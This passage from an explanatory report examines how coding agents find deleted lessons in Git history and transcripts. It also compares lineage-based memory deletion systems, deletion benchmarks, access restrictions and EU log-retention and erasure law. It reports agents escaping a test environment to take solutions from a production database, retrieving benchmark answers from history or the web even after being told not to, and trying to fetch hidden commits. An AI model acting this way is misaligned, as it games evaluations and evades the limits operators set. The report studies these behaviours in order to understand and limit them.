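Rajendhran compares these cases with the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and, in his account, took the test's solutions from a production database. METR's August report differs somewhat on motive, concluding that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

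### What prompts a search

Jain notes that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping, a common instruction for long-running agents. The effort setting may matter too. The table shows Opus 4.8's percentage scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, another benchmark in the same family.

| Effort setting | History and web open | History and web closed | Difference in points |
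|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.5 | 74.4 | 5.2 |
| Medium | 81.9 | 77.8 | 4.0 |
| High | 83.1 | 79.3 | 3.8 |
| Extra high | 88.9 | 80.7 | 8.2 |
| Maximum | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |

Open access helped about twice as much at the two highest settings as at the others. These differences measure how much searching helped, not how often agents searched.

Adams and colleagues told a model that was especially prone to looking things up not to use online solutions or copy from other branches, tags or logs. In early tests, the model looked things up less often after this instruction but didn't stop.

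An agent can also start searching because of a clue. One task in Jain's audit concerned an old bug in jq, a data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine, but that copy included the fix and worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and looked for the solution.

Deleting a lesson can leave references to it behind. The index of the shop agent's notes might still list a deleted file on payment tests, or a release checklist might include the instruction "handle payment failures as described in the notes". An agent that follows such a reference and finds nothing has a good reason to check the Git history or old transcripts. An operator who removes the lesson should also remove the references to it.

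Even without a loose end, an agent might search because past work would make its task easier. A project with months of history probably contains records of the same test failing before, and reading them is faster than investigating from scratch. People wouldn't normally call this cheating, since a careful developer would also read old commits about payments before changing the payment code. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a graphics program and took inspiration from a similar one on its author's website. They regard finding related, solved problems as an important engineering skill and couldn't simply classify the run as a hack.

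### Agents and their own records

At least one agent reports having restored its own lost notes (Bob, 2026, *Silent Corruption*). Bob is an autonomous agent that runs dozens of sessions a day, keeps its notes in Git and publishes a blog. In April 2026, one of its sessions tried to add a result to a file of ideas and instead replaced all 248 lines with a single bullet point. Hours later, another session ran a news digest, which listed 20 new items and none that the agent was already tracking. Bob had been tracking ideas for months, so this was clearly wrong. It checked the file, found the faulty commit in the Git log and restored the last good version, which took about ten minutes.

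This is an agent's account of its own work, and the loss was an accident. But the later session had only the symptoms as evidence, and an operator's deletion could produce the same ones. Bob also proposes an automatic check that flags any commit removing more than half of a structured notes file. It would flag a large deliberate deletion as damage but miss the removal of the single line about payment tests, which is also unlikely to reduce any count to zero.

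Some users have the opposite complaint, that agents search their own records badly or not at all. The page for *csift 0.10.4* lists several cases. One agent deleted project files and, when the user asked it to recover them from its transcript, restored them only partially and then started rewriting them from memory. Another, after a compaction, asked the user to resend images that were still in the transcript. A third wrongly concluded that the user had never told it something, because it searched only the transcript entries labelled as the user's. The user had given the answer in a dialogue box, and Claude Code records such answers as tool results.

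These stories advertise a tool meant to solve the problem, so they don't show how common it is. They suggest that transcripts are harder for an agent to search than Git. Git has well-known search commands, which coding models have presumably seen many times in training, whereas raw transcripts have an awkward format that varies between products. If transcripts are harder to search, an agent is more likely to find a deleted lesson in the repository than in an old session log, unless it has a tool like csift.

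### Would an agent search for a deleted lesson?

The benchmark audits show that agents will search for useful text without being told where it is. They are weaker evidence that an agent would look for its own deleted lessons. In a benchmark built from fixed bugs, a solution already exists and finding it can complete the whole task, whereas the payment rule helps with only one step. An agent that starts a new session also doesn't remember the deleted rule, so without a clue it can't know that anything is missing.

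However, an agent can find the rule while looking for something else. If a payment test fails in June, for example, a search of the history for "payment tests" could return both the March and May commits. Every agent in Superconductor's audit ran Git commands, most often to read the log, so agents would have many chances to come across old text. Accidental discovery seems more likely than a deliberate search for deleted memories.

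An agent that finds the rule in the repository can see that someone removed it, and that person may have written in the commit message that it was wrong. In an April transcript, the same rule appears as current advice. An agent might therefore be more inclined to follow the rule if it finds it in the transcript, though none of these audits tested this.

None of the audits deleted a lesson from an agent's memory, left copies within reach and counted how often the agent looked for them. AfterDeleteBench doesn't measure this either, because its software gives the surviving memory directly to the model. An experiment on this question would need at least three groups of agents doing the same work. One would keep the lesson, one would lose it from memory while copies remained in the transcripts and history, and one would never have had it. The researchers would record how often each agent opened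 old records, whether it found the lesson and whether it acted on it. If the agents that had lost the lesson searched more than those that had never had it, the deletion had probably left clues.

An operator can run a small version of this test by deleting a harmless lesson and checking the agent's tool logs. A short test can give false comfort, though. If an agent makes no searches in *n* independent runs, the highest search rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

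1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

| Runs without a search | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

By the same formula, zero retrieved fixes in about 90 runs of GPT-5.5 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At 3%, an agent that works every day would have a nearly even chance of searching at least once in 20 sessions.

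## What would a complete deletion have to reach, and what would it cost?

An operator who doesn't want to rely on the agent never looking for surviving copies of the lesson can try to remove them all. A text search would miss reworded copies and the retry script. Several recent systems instead record which memories the agent wrote from which others, so that deleting one also removes everything derived from it. This works well for the records they track, but a single deletion can remove a large part of the agent's memory. None of these systems tracks a project's code, its repository or other people's notes.

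### Following a record to its descendants

In *Forget the Lineage*, a *source* is something the agent received, such as a user's message or a tool result. Every record that the agent writes has *parents*, the records it was written from, and its *ancestors* are its parents, their parents and so on. If Φ is the set of records to forget and Anc(o) is the set of ancestors of a record o, the lineage closure is

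Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅}.

The closure contains the forgotten records and every record that has at least one of them among its ancestors. A small version of the online shop example has four records:

| Record | Contents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| s | Output of the March payment tests | None |
| f | The line in the agent's notes | s |
| r | The weekly summary | s |
| w | A release checklist that the agent wrote from the summary | r |

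Cl({s}) contains all four records, because s is an ancestor of the other three. Cl({f}) contains only f. When the operator deletes the line in the notes in May, even a system that followed every link would leave the test output, the summary and the checklist, because none of them came from that line. To delete all four records, the operator has to start from the March output, which is also the best evidence of the fault.

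*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* defines the same set by working forwards. If context<sup>−1</sup>(m) is the set of messages that the model wrote with m in view, the dependence set of m is

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ ⋃ Dep(m′), over all m′ in context<sup>−1</sup>(m).

The agent wrote nothing with f or w in context, so Dep(f) = {f} and Dep(w) = {w}. It wrote w with r in context, so Dep(r) = {r, w}. Dep(s) = {s, f, r, w}, which equals Cl({s}). The two definitions always agree if "parent" is defined as any item in the model's context at the time of writing.

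### Why the whole context counts

It is hard to tell which parts of its context a model used. *Forget the Lineage* avoids this problem with a *sound rule*, under which a record's parents are all the records whose text was in the context when the model wrote it. To apply the rule, the software only needs access to the prompt.

The rule captures all influence because a model's output depends on its context, its weights and some random choices. If nothing in the context came from s, directly or through other records, the output can't contain anything from s. This argument applies to each record in the order the agent wrote them, so every record outside the closure is free of s.

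The rule doesn't affect what the weights already hold, and it doesn't remove a fact that also appears in another source, such as an April test run with the same pattern of failures. It also can't reach copies made outside the system before the deletion, such as the page where a colleague pasted the advice.

The proof also assumes that the sources are independent, which is doubtful for a coding agent. A test result counts as a source without parents, but once the agent has written the retry script, the script affects every later result. People can also pass information back to the agent by repeating something it told them. Ohrimenko describes a related gap in her own system, which doesn't link one user message to another. If a user deletes the message "I live in Paris", a later message about running beside the Seine stays.

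### How LinEra makes descendants unreadable

LinEra, the system in *Forget the Lineage*, encrypts every record and forgets by destroying the means of computing keys. The four records above are enough to show how it works:

1. LinEra starts from one secret master key. A one-way function turns it into a left and a right value, and turns each of those into two more. Two levels give four end values, F(00), F(01), F(10) and F(11). The real system has 32 levels, which give over four billion end values, and each record receives one at random.
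2. Suppose s receives F(01), f receives F(00), r receives F(10) and w receives F(11). The key of a source is its end value. The key of a derived record combines its own end value with its parents' keys, using another one-way function H:
   - k<sub>s</sub> = F(01)
   - k<sub>f</sub> = H(k<sub>s</sub>, F(00))
   - k<sub>r</sub> = H(k<sub>s</sub>, F(10))
   - k<sub>w</sub> = H(k<sub>r</sub>, F(11))
3. To forget s, LinEra discards the master key and keeps just enough to compute every end value except F(01). Here that means F(00) itself and the right-hand value from the first level, which still gives F(10) and F(11). Cryptographers call this *puncturing* the key.
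4. Nobody can now compute k<sub>s</sub>. Without it, nobody can compute k<sub>f</sub> or k<sub>r</sub>, and without k<sub>r</sub>, nobody can compute k<sub>w</sub>.

One puncture makes all four records unreadable, and LinEra doesn't have to find the descendants first. In a test with a million records, forgetting one took about nine milliseconds.

The method covers backups because they contain only encrypted records. An operator may be unable to change last month's backup, but its copies of s, f, r and w can't be decrypted because their keys no longer exist. The same applies to text left in free database pages. LinEra stores embeddings in small groups and encrypts each group with a key made from all its members' keys, so old copies of the search index also become unreadable.

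This protection fails if a backup also contains the old master key. The researchers suggest keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device built to guard keys, or in a file sealed by the computer's security chip. LinEra also leaves the links between records unencrypted, along with the records' sizes and dates, so an intruder can see that a forgotten record existed and how many others came from it, but can't read any of them.

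### The planted secrets

The researchers tested LinEra on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between two people. In about a quarter of the sessions, they inserted a message with an invented secret, such as a new door code and the name of the building manager. A language model then read the sessions in order. For each one, it was also shown the three most similar earlier memories, and it wrote a summary and up to eight facts.

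After deleting the planted messages, the researchers gave an attacker every file and all the current keys. They counted a secret as recovered if the attacker could do any of the following:

- read its exact number or name in a record;
- find the number or name in the raw bytes of a file;
- pick the true sentence out of 100 candidates by comparing embeddings;
- read a derived record that mentioned the secret's subject.

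| Method of deletion | Recovered, 1.5-billion-parameter writer (of 35) | Recovered, 7-billion-parameter writer (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 70 |
| A separate key for each record | 22 | 67 |
| One key for every five sessions | 22 | 67 |
| LinEra, with only the three closest records as parents | 3 | 13 |
| LinEra, with the whole context as parents | 0 | 0 |

Separate keys protect the deleted message itself, including its traces on disk, but not the model's own copies, which have other keys. The larger model copied the exact secret into its memories in 60 of 71 cases, compared with 14 of 35 for the smaller one, so an agent that keeps more exact notes probably leaves more behind after a deletion.

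The design guarantees the zero in the last row for everything LinEra encrypts, so the other rows are more informative. They also include looser matches, such as the 13 cases for the version with three parents, in which the attacker learned only the subject of the secret. That version would suit an operator who wants to keep as much memory as possible, but it can't guarantee that a deletion is complete.

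The guarantee requires erasing more records than ordinary deletion does. In the run with 35 secrets, ordinary deletion removed only the 35 messages. LinEra erased 56 records when it counted three parents and 526 when it counted the whole context.

### The cost law

A derived record survives only if nobody deletes any of the source messages in its ancestry. If f source messages lie behind it, and users delete a random share p of all messages, its chance of survival is about

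(1 − p)<sup>f</sup>.

For f = 3.8 and p = 1%, this is 0.99<sup>3.8</sup> ≈ 0.963, so about 3.7% of such records should disappear. *Forget the Lineage* reports 3.8% for the larger model when it wrote facts from windows of four messages, where f averaged 3.8.

When the same model summarised whole sessions and could also read its earlier memories, f averaged 181.5. Deleting 1% of the messages then erased 73.0% of the derived records. For that average, the formula predicts a loss of 84%, well above the measured one.

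The average f is misleading here because f varies so much between records. Suppose one record has 3 source messages behind it and another has 360, which again average 181.5. Deleting 1% of messages erases the first with a probability of 3% and the second with a probability of 97%, which averages 50% instead of 84%. The longer ancestry can't make up for the shorter one because the probability of erasure can't exceed 100%. In the real conversations, records from early sessions had few earlier memories behind them. When the researchers applied the formula to each record separately and averaged the results, the prediction fell to 77.2%. The remaining gap of about four points may be chance, since they made only three random selections of messages. In the four-message windows, f hardly varied, so the average worked well.

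Deleting 1% of the messages in this run means deleting about 60, which is more than most operators would need to delete at once. But in the run with the smaller model, deleting even one message erased an average of 58 of the 967 derived records, and as many as 234.

### Keeping more of the memory

The formula suggests giving the model less to read when it writes a memory. The researchers tried this with the smaller model on two conversations. The answer score, taken before any deletion, measures from 0 to 100 how closely the agent's answers match the words of the correct ones.

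| What the model reads at a time | Model calls | Average f | Lost when 1% of messages go | Lost when 10% go | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 messages | 409 | 2.0 | 2.0% | 18.6% | 23.5 |
| 4 messages | 214 | 3.8 | 3.9% | 33.0% | 24.1 |
| 8 messages | 116 | 7.0 | 7.0% | 51.7% | 20.7 |
| 16 messages | 70 | 11.7 | 12.0% | 66.8% | 18.2 |
| A whole session and earlier memories | 38 | 126.2 | 64.4% | 100% | 12.9 |

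Small windows lost much less and led to better answers, but they needed more model calls. The scores come from only 60 questions, so the difference between two-message and four-message windows means little. Small windows also led to more word-for-word copying of secrets, which makes tracking the copies more important. A model that sees only four messages at a time may never write a lesson that depends on comparing March with April.

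The other remedy is *re-derivation*, in which the model rewrites the lost memories from what is left. With the larger model and whole sessions, deleting 1% of the messages cut the answer score from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the memories of 169 sessions took 19 minutes on one graphics card and brought the score back to 27.9. With four-message windows, the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7, and rewriting 57 windows restored it fully.

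These results come from conversations and fairly small models. A coding agent may have dozens of files and long test logs in view when it saves a note, so its f could be large however the operator sets up the memory. Even with mem0's ten-message window, only 3 of 130 memories survived in a LinEra test. If the April test output survives, the model might also re-derive the payment rule from it.

### Deleting, repairing and replaying

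Other systems follow similar links but differ in what they do with the affected records. Ohrimenko's DeLLM sits between the user and the model and controls the model's input. It sends each question to a fresh session with up to five related earlier messages, and records links from the question and those messages to the reply. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM follows the links and deletes everything it reaches.

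DeLLM depends on this narrow context. Most chatbots give the model at least the previous exchange, so each reply depends on the one before it. Deleting one message would then require deleting the rest of the conversation.

When Ohrimenko repeated her test on the 100 invented people with DeLLM, the two small models correctly answered only 2.5% of the questions about deleted facts, almost as few as with no memory. They still answered every question about the other facts. Removing all similar messages deleted facts as thoroughly only when Ohrimenko set the similarity threshold so low that accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell to 25.8%. On one set of ready-made conversations, DeLLM's narrow context made it five to seven percentage points less accurate than a model that saw everything, though DeLLM did better on a set with longer messages.

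Nobody had recorded the links in those ready-made conversations, so Ohrimenko could only delete messages by similarity. Depending on the threshold, the model still correctly answered 18% or 40% of the questions about the deleted facts, compared with 13% when it had no memory. An operator who installs a system to record links will have the same problem with everything the agent wrote before then.

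Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, concentrate on restoring what a deletion takes away. Their system tracks links between stored records, summaries, cached tool outputs and skills. It first withdraws every descendant of the deleted record, so that the agent can't use an outdated item while repairs are under way. Then it tries to rebuild the items from the remaining material. A rebuilt item returns to service only if it passes a set of checks and the system has also rebuilt everything it depends on. Since repairs cost computing time, the system chooses the permitted set of repairs with the highest value of

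total benefit − λ × total cost,

where the operator sets λ according to how much cost matters.

With complete links, MemoRepair left none of the affected items in use after a deletion, as its design guarantees. Six existing memory systems left 70% to 90% of them in use. MemoRepair restored only 22.4% of the repairable items on a tool-use benchmark and 5.1% on a long-task benchmark, where many items needed the deleted record as input. Attempting every repair would have raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%, at about 1.6 times the cost.

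The set of links has to be nearly complete, because one missing link can hide everything derived through it. When Zhao and colleagues removed a random 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use. With 5% missing, 61.8% did. These figures are close to what we would expect if reaching a typical item took about 19 intact links, since 1 − 0.99<sup>19</sup> is about 17% and 1 − 0.95<sup>19</sup> is about 62%. In the online shop, the missing link is between the rule and the copy the colleague pasted into the team's notes.

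A running session is a special case because the agent normally reads the whole conversation at every step. Everything after the lesson's arrival is then part of its closure, which is why Yao and colleagues replay all of it without the lesson. If the lesson arrived at step τ of a session with T steps, this takes

T − τ + 1

steps. They prove that no exact method can guarantee fewer if all it can do is reuse saved states and run the agent forward. For a lesson that arrived at step 150 of 200, replay takes 51 steps instead of the 200 that a full restart would need.

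In 280 test sessions, replay leaked nothing and led to the same tool calls as a full restart. It recomputed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for the restart, but most of that saving came from ordinary caching, because a restart that reused the cached text recomputed only 202 tokens. In the test with a revoked preference, agents that kept the preference in their session avoided the unwanted provider every time. After replay, agents avoided it in 32% of cases, the same rate as agents that had never seen the preference.

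Replay assumes that the user's later messages would not have changed, but people often react to what an agent does. For the payment rule, replay would have been useful in March, before the session ended.

| System | What it tracks | What it repairs | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinEra | All stored records in the writer's context | Nothing by itself, but the model can rewrite lost memories | None of the 71 secrets; the links between records stay visible |
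| DeLLM | The messages behind each reply | Nothing; Ohrimenko proposes rewriting summaries but hasn't tested it | Answers to 2.5% of questions; facts that other user messages imply |
| MemoRepair | Links between records, summaries, tool outputs and skills | Items that it can rebuild and check | Nothing with complete links, 17.7% of items with 1% of links missing |
| Replay | The steps of a running session | Everything after the lesson arrived | Nothing in the tests, but outside actions and the weights keep their traces |

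### Asking an agent to forget

Most users can't install any of this and can only ask an agent to forget. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well asking works. Their benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 invented dialogues spread over many sessions, with 135 requests to forget anything from a single fact to a whole subject or period. Each dialogue has a second version with small talk in place of the requests, so that a system gets no credit for forgetting something it never stored.

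Xie and colleagues tested deletion requests on six memory systems with up to three language models, and on two of the models given the whole dialogue. A request passed only if the system withheld the information under direct questions and five kinds of trick question, remembered unrelated facts, and could still learn similar new facts. The best combination passed two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none.

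One wrong answer fails a request, so the pass rate makes the systems look worse than a typical user might find them. On direct questions alone, the best memory system, LangMem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, forgot in 40.6% of cases, and Mem0 with GPT-5.6 Luna forgot in 8.5%.

The failures happen mainly because a deletion request usually deletes nothing. The simplest system stores the request as another message. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of conversation once and never edits the result. LangMem can delete, but with GPT-5.6 Luna it deleted far too much and afterwards answered only 20% of the questions about facts the user wanted to keep. Requests to replace a fact went better, and with the two stronger models every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value stayed in storage, and trick questions often got the systems to reveal it.

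An operator who edits the store directly doesn't need the agent to understand a request, but still has to deal with the derived records. BEMULA covers only conversations, not the traces that agents with tools leave elsewhere.

### If the lesson is also in the weights

Deleting stored copies isn't enough if a developer has trained the model on them. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem *backflow*. The model can produce the deleted information from its weights and save it in memory again, or surviving memories can bring back what training removed from the weights.

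Wang and colleagues' method cleans the memory first and then trains the model to give nearly random answers about the forgotten material. On one set of medical exam questions, accuracy from memory fell from 78% to 14% for the forgotten items. Without the memory, the model still answered 73% of them correctly, compared with 85.7% when only the memory was cleaned, probably because it could work out many of the answers from other medical knowledge. The method keeps summaries that have other surviving sources, whereas LinEra would erase them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss information that passes between agents.

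*Forget the Lineage* also cites a 2026 benchmark, *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, as part of its evidence that deleted memories keep influencing later answers. Few operators could retrain a commercial model, and retraining would achieve little for the payment rule, since rerunning a flaky test is common practice in software.

### The places to clean

The operator should first pause the agents and background jobs that write memories, then look for all the copies before destroying the transcripts and commits that lead to them. For the online shop, a complete deletion would have to cover these places:

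| Place | Who controls it | What to do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's notes and memory entries | The operator | Delete the lesson and everything derived from it | Rewordings with no recorded link |
| Summaries | The operator | Rewrite them from sources without the lesson | Clues in those sources |
| Transcripts | The operator, and the vendor for its own copies | Delete them or let them expire | Diagnostic files and the vendor's logs |
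| Running sessions | The operator | End them, or replay them from before the lesson arrived | Files and messages that the agent has already sent |
| Repository history | The operator, colleagues and the hosting service | Rewrite the history and replace every clone | Forks, pull-request pages and build logs |
| Retry script, test settings and comments | The development team | Find and change them by hand | Faults that the team missed while the script hid them |
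| Search index | The operator or the search provider | Update and rebuild it, or destroy its key | Unencrypted copies of the old index |
| History tables and free database pages | The database administrator | Clear and overwrite them, or destroy their key | Unencrypted backups |
| Cached answers and tool results | Whoever runs the application | Clear the cache | Answers that someone has saved elsewhere |
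| Team notes | The page's owner | Correct the page and remove its old versions | Quotations and pasted copies |
| Other agents' memories | Each agent's operator | Delete the lesson and its descendants in every store | Stores that nobody knows about |
| Backups | Whoever runs the backup system | Delete them, let them expire, or destroy their key | Any backup that includes an old key |
| Public web pages | The owners of the sites | Ask for removal | Archives and replies that quote the advice |
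| Model weights | The model's developer | Retrain the model | General knowledge that leads to the same rule |

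## Is it enough to keep the surviving copies out of the agent's reach?

An operator can leave the surviving copies where they are and stop the agent from reading them. This is often much easier than finding and destroying every copy, and it can be enough if the aim is to change what the agent does. It isn't enough to protect private data, because other people may still be able to read the copies.

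### Hiding a record instead of erasing it

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* defines deletion strictly but doesn't require physical erasure. Ohrimenko's goal is to keep deleted messages out of the model's context, so her system, DeLLM, could mark a message and everything derived from it as unavailable and leave the data in storage.

RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, part of a security guide, has a similar goal. It recommends disabling, encrypting or purging old memories so that AI systems can't retrieve them. RAND presents these as alternatives, but they protect against different people. Anyone who can open the database can read a disabled memory, but they also need the key to read an encrypted one.

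Disabling is enough for the payment rule, which hardly anyone outside the team would want to read, but not for a diagnosis, because a thief who copies the database can ignore the mark that disables a record. Ohrimenko also warns that retained data can leak through an agent's tools, for example when an attacker plants instructions that make the agent send private information to someone else. Hiding the record prevents this only if none of the agent's tools can get around the restriction.

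Some copies have to stay within the agent's reach. The agent needs the project's code to do its work, so the operator has to change the retry script rather than hide it.

### The cost of restricting access

An operator can restrict access in several ways, and each takes away something that the agent uses in ordinary work:

| Measure | What the agent can no longer do | What can still get through |
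|---|---|---|
| Separate permissions for logs | Look up details that compaction dropped, or recover a lost file from an old session | Summaries and notes based on the logs |
| A repository without its history | Find out when a fault appeared or why someone changed a line | The retry script, comments and other current files |
| Filtered retrieval | Use good records that the filter hides by mistake | Rewordings that the filter misses |
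| Restricted network access | Read online documentation or install new packages | Copies on sites that the operator still allows |

Separate permissions only work if the agent's tools run under a different user account from the one that can read the logs. Otherwise, a command the agent runs can open any transcript the user can open. The operator can still look things up and pass the agent an excerpt, which takes time but lets a person check the excerpt before the agent sees it.

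The operator doesn't have to withhold the repository's history forever. Git can make a *shallow clone*, which contains only recent commits. If the agent's clone starts with the May commit that deleted the line, the agent has no earlier version to compare it with, so the line doesn't appear. The agent gets a useful history again as the team adds commits. However, it can still read the May commit's message, and "remove wrong advice about rerunning payment tests" would reveal most of the lesson. The operator also has to prevent the agent from fetching older commits from the server, since two agents in Superconductor's tests tried to fetch them.

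Cursor measured lower benchmark scores with the history and network closed, but these had given access to finished solutions. The drop is therefore a poor guide to how much the same restrictions would hurt ordinary work, since a shop's history seldom contains the fix for a new fault, though it may contain clues.

Filtering by meaning also hides records that the agent should keep. In Ohrimenko's small test of deletion by similarity, with a threshold of 0.2, the model correctly answered 9% of the questions about the deleted facts, and its accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 86%. Hiding the same messages instead of deleting them should have the same effect on its answers.

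A filter that uses record numbers avoids this loss, but it hides only the records that someone has identified. The operator also has to test the filter. Ding and colleagues point out that benchmarks for memory retrieval usually score whether the right content comes back, not whether the agent was allowed to see it. A memory system could therefore score well and still return records that the operator meant to hide.

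### What investigators need from the logs

In May, the shop's operator also needs to know which releases went out after the agent ignored a failed payment test, because customers may be owed refunds. The answer is probably in the transcripts and build logs, which would be destroyed by deleting the lesson completely.

Ding and colleagues propose that every action carry a reference to the stored records that led to it. If a record later turns out to be wrong, the operator only has to review the decisions that refer to it. Without these references, an investigator can read what the memory contains now but has to guess which entry led to a past action. Of the 435 works in their survey, 88 deal with auditing and only 27 include any way to roll back the effects of a bad record.

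The survey also distinguishes between kinds of rollback. Restoring an earlier version of a note is fairly easy. Compensating for a half-finished task is harder, and fewer systems can reverse an outside effect such as a payment. In the shop, the operator can delete the rule in seconds but can't arrange the refunds without knowing which payments went wrong.

Deleting individual entries from a log can spoil the rest of it as evidence. An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes, so an investigator can use it to replay what happened. Ding and colleagues note that pruning such a log breaks the record of where its contents came from. If the operator blocks the agent's access instead of deleting entries, investigators keep the whole log. The same permissions can also stop the agent from editing the log, which makes it more trustworthy.

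### Retention and erasure in European law

European Union law will require some operators to keep logs, and it can also require them to erase personal data in those logs.

The retention duty comes from the EU's AI Act and covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI for listed sensitive uses, such as biometric identification and recruitment, and AI in certain products subject to EU safety rules. The shop's coding agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that ranked the shop's job applicants probably would be.

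The European Commission's *Article 12*, which gives the Act's text as of April 2026, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires providers of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default, which would be too short if they were an organisation's only logs.

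None of these duties applies yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's note, the rules for the listed uses were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons include delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that will assess compliance. For systems already in use before their date, the rules apply only if the design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

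The duty to erase comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies. The article (reproduced in *Right of deletion* by Agencia Tributaria, the Spanish tax agency) gives people the right to have their personal data erased without undue delay on certain grounds. For example, an organisation may no longer need the data, or a person may have withdrawn their consent and the organisation may have no other legal basis for using it.

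Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists exceptions to this right in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. An organisation can refuse to erase data it needs to comply with a legal obligation or for a legal claim. Other exceptions cover freedom of expression, public health, archiving in the public interest and research. The exception for archiving and research applies only where erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it, according to the text of Article 17 reproduced by DATUREX, a data-protection firm.

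Suppose the shop charged a customer twice, and the customer asks it to erase their data. The shop could probably keep the payment records and test logs it needs for a dispute over the charge. It would have a much weaker case for keeping an unrelated remark about the customer's health that the agent had saved. Hiding the remark from the agent would not meet the request, because the shop would still have it.

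The GDPR's Article 17 has an exception for legal obligations, and the AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless other law, "in particular" data-protection law, provides otherwise. This wording alone doesn't settle what an operator should do if someone asks for erasure in the second month. Until the AI Act's logging duties apply, an operator can't cite them as the legal obligation and needs another ground for refusing to erase a log.

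Operators can avoid some of this conflict by keeping the text of memories out of the log. Article 12 requires a record of relevant events, which needn't always include the full conversation. A log could record that the agent read memory entry 4127 before it ranked an applicant, while the text of that entry is kept in a separate store where the operator can erase it. That won't work for remote biometric identification, because the log must include the input data that led to a match.

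In one case, Article 26 requires both record-keeping and erasure. Police who use AI to identify a suspect from biometric data after the event must document every use. If the responsible authority refuses to authorise a search, the police must stop it and delete the personal data linked to it. The police file can therefore still show that the search took place after the data has been deleted.

### Deleted decisions that agents repeat

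An agent that can't see a deleted lesson also can't see why someone rejected it. The blog post *What You Deleted Is Invisible to Your Coding Agent* (tianpan.co) argues that coding agents often reverse a team's past decisions for this reason. An agent starts from the current files, which don't show that something is missing on purpose. It may rewrite a helper function the team just deleted, reinstall a library the team replaced, or restore a test someone removed because it failed at random. It may also merge modules the team separated after an outage, or remove a check that protects one customer's unusual data.

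The post gives no measurements, and its claim that most agents don't read Git history without being asked fits poorly with Superconductor's audit, in which every agent ran Git commands. But an agent that reads the log may still not find the reason for a deletion, because a commit records what changed and the explanation may be in a chat or an incident report that the agent never sees. Hiding the history makes the reason even harder to find, since the agent can no longer read the commit message.

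For the payment rule, the likely result is that the agent relearns it the next time a payment test fails.

tianpan.co's remedy is to keep a record of rejected decisions in the codebase, alongside the usual instructions about what to do. For a deleted lesson, this creates a new problem, because a note that rejects the lesson usually has to restate it. DeLLM doesn't store deletion requests by default. Ohrimenko warns that a system that does store them must keep them out of the model's context, or they defeat the purpose of the deletion.

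How harmful the note is depends on the lesson it records. "Do not mention that the user lives in Paris" is another copy of a private fact. "Do not use the old deployment password, which still works" gives the agent a method it might not have found by itself. A note against rerunning tests reveals very little, since a coding model doesn't need the note to learn that tests can be rerun.

The operator can often leave out the old practice and state only the right one, but the wording needs care. Here are some notes that the shop's operator might write:

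| Note | Likely effect when a payment test fails | What it reveals about the deleted lesson |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not rerun the payment tests until they pass." | The agent doesn't keep rerunning the test, but may not know what to do instead | The whole method |
| "The payment tests must pass before a release." | The agent may rerun the test until it passes | Nothing |
| "Report the first payment test failure, with its output, and hold the release until someone has found the cause." | The agent reports the failure and waits | At most, that someone once ignored a failure |

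An agent can comply with the second note by doing what the operator wanted to stop. The third note rules this out without mentioning reruns. The operator could add "because these failures can mean that customers are charged twice". This would address tianpan.co's complaint about missing explanations and might help the agent treat refund tests with the same care.

Suppose the operator adds the third note with its reason but forgets to remove the retry loop from the script. An agent that checks only the script's final result still sees no failure to report. If it reads the full output, it may notice that the script conflicts with the note and tell the operator. Once the team removes the loop, the first failure stops the release whether or not the agent reads the full output.

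The note also helps if the agent finds an old copy of the rule, such as an April transcript that recommends rerunning the tests, because it gives the agent a newer instruction and a reason to prefer it. Without the note, nothing in the agent's current instructions would contradict the transcript. Even with the note, the agent may still follow the old advice, as agents in Shen and colleagues' experiments sometimes did even when their prompt forbade it.

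A correcting note therefore suits bad working practices better than secrets. A private fact usually needs no replacement, so the operator can delete it without leaving a note. For the old deployment password, the operator can write "use the credentials in the team's password manager" and cancel the old password, which makes any surviving copy useless.
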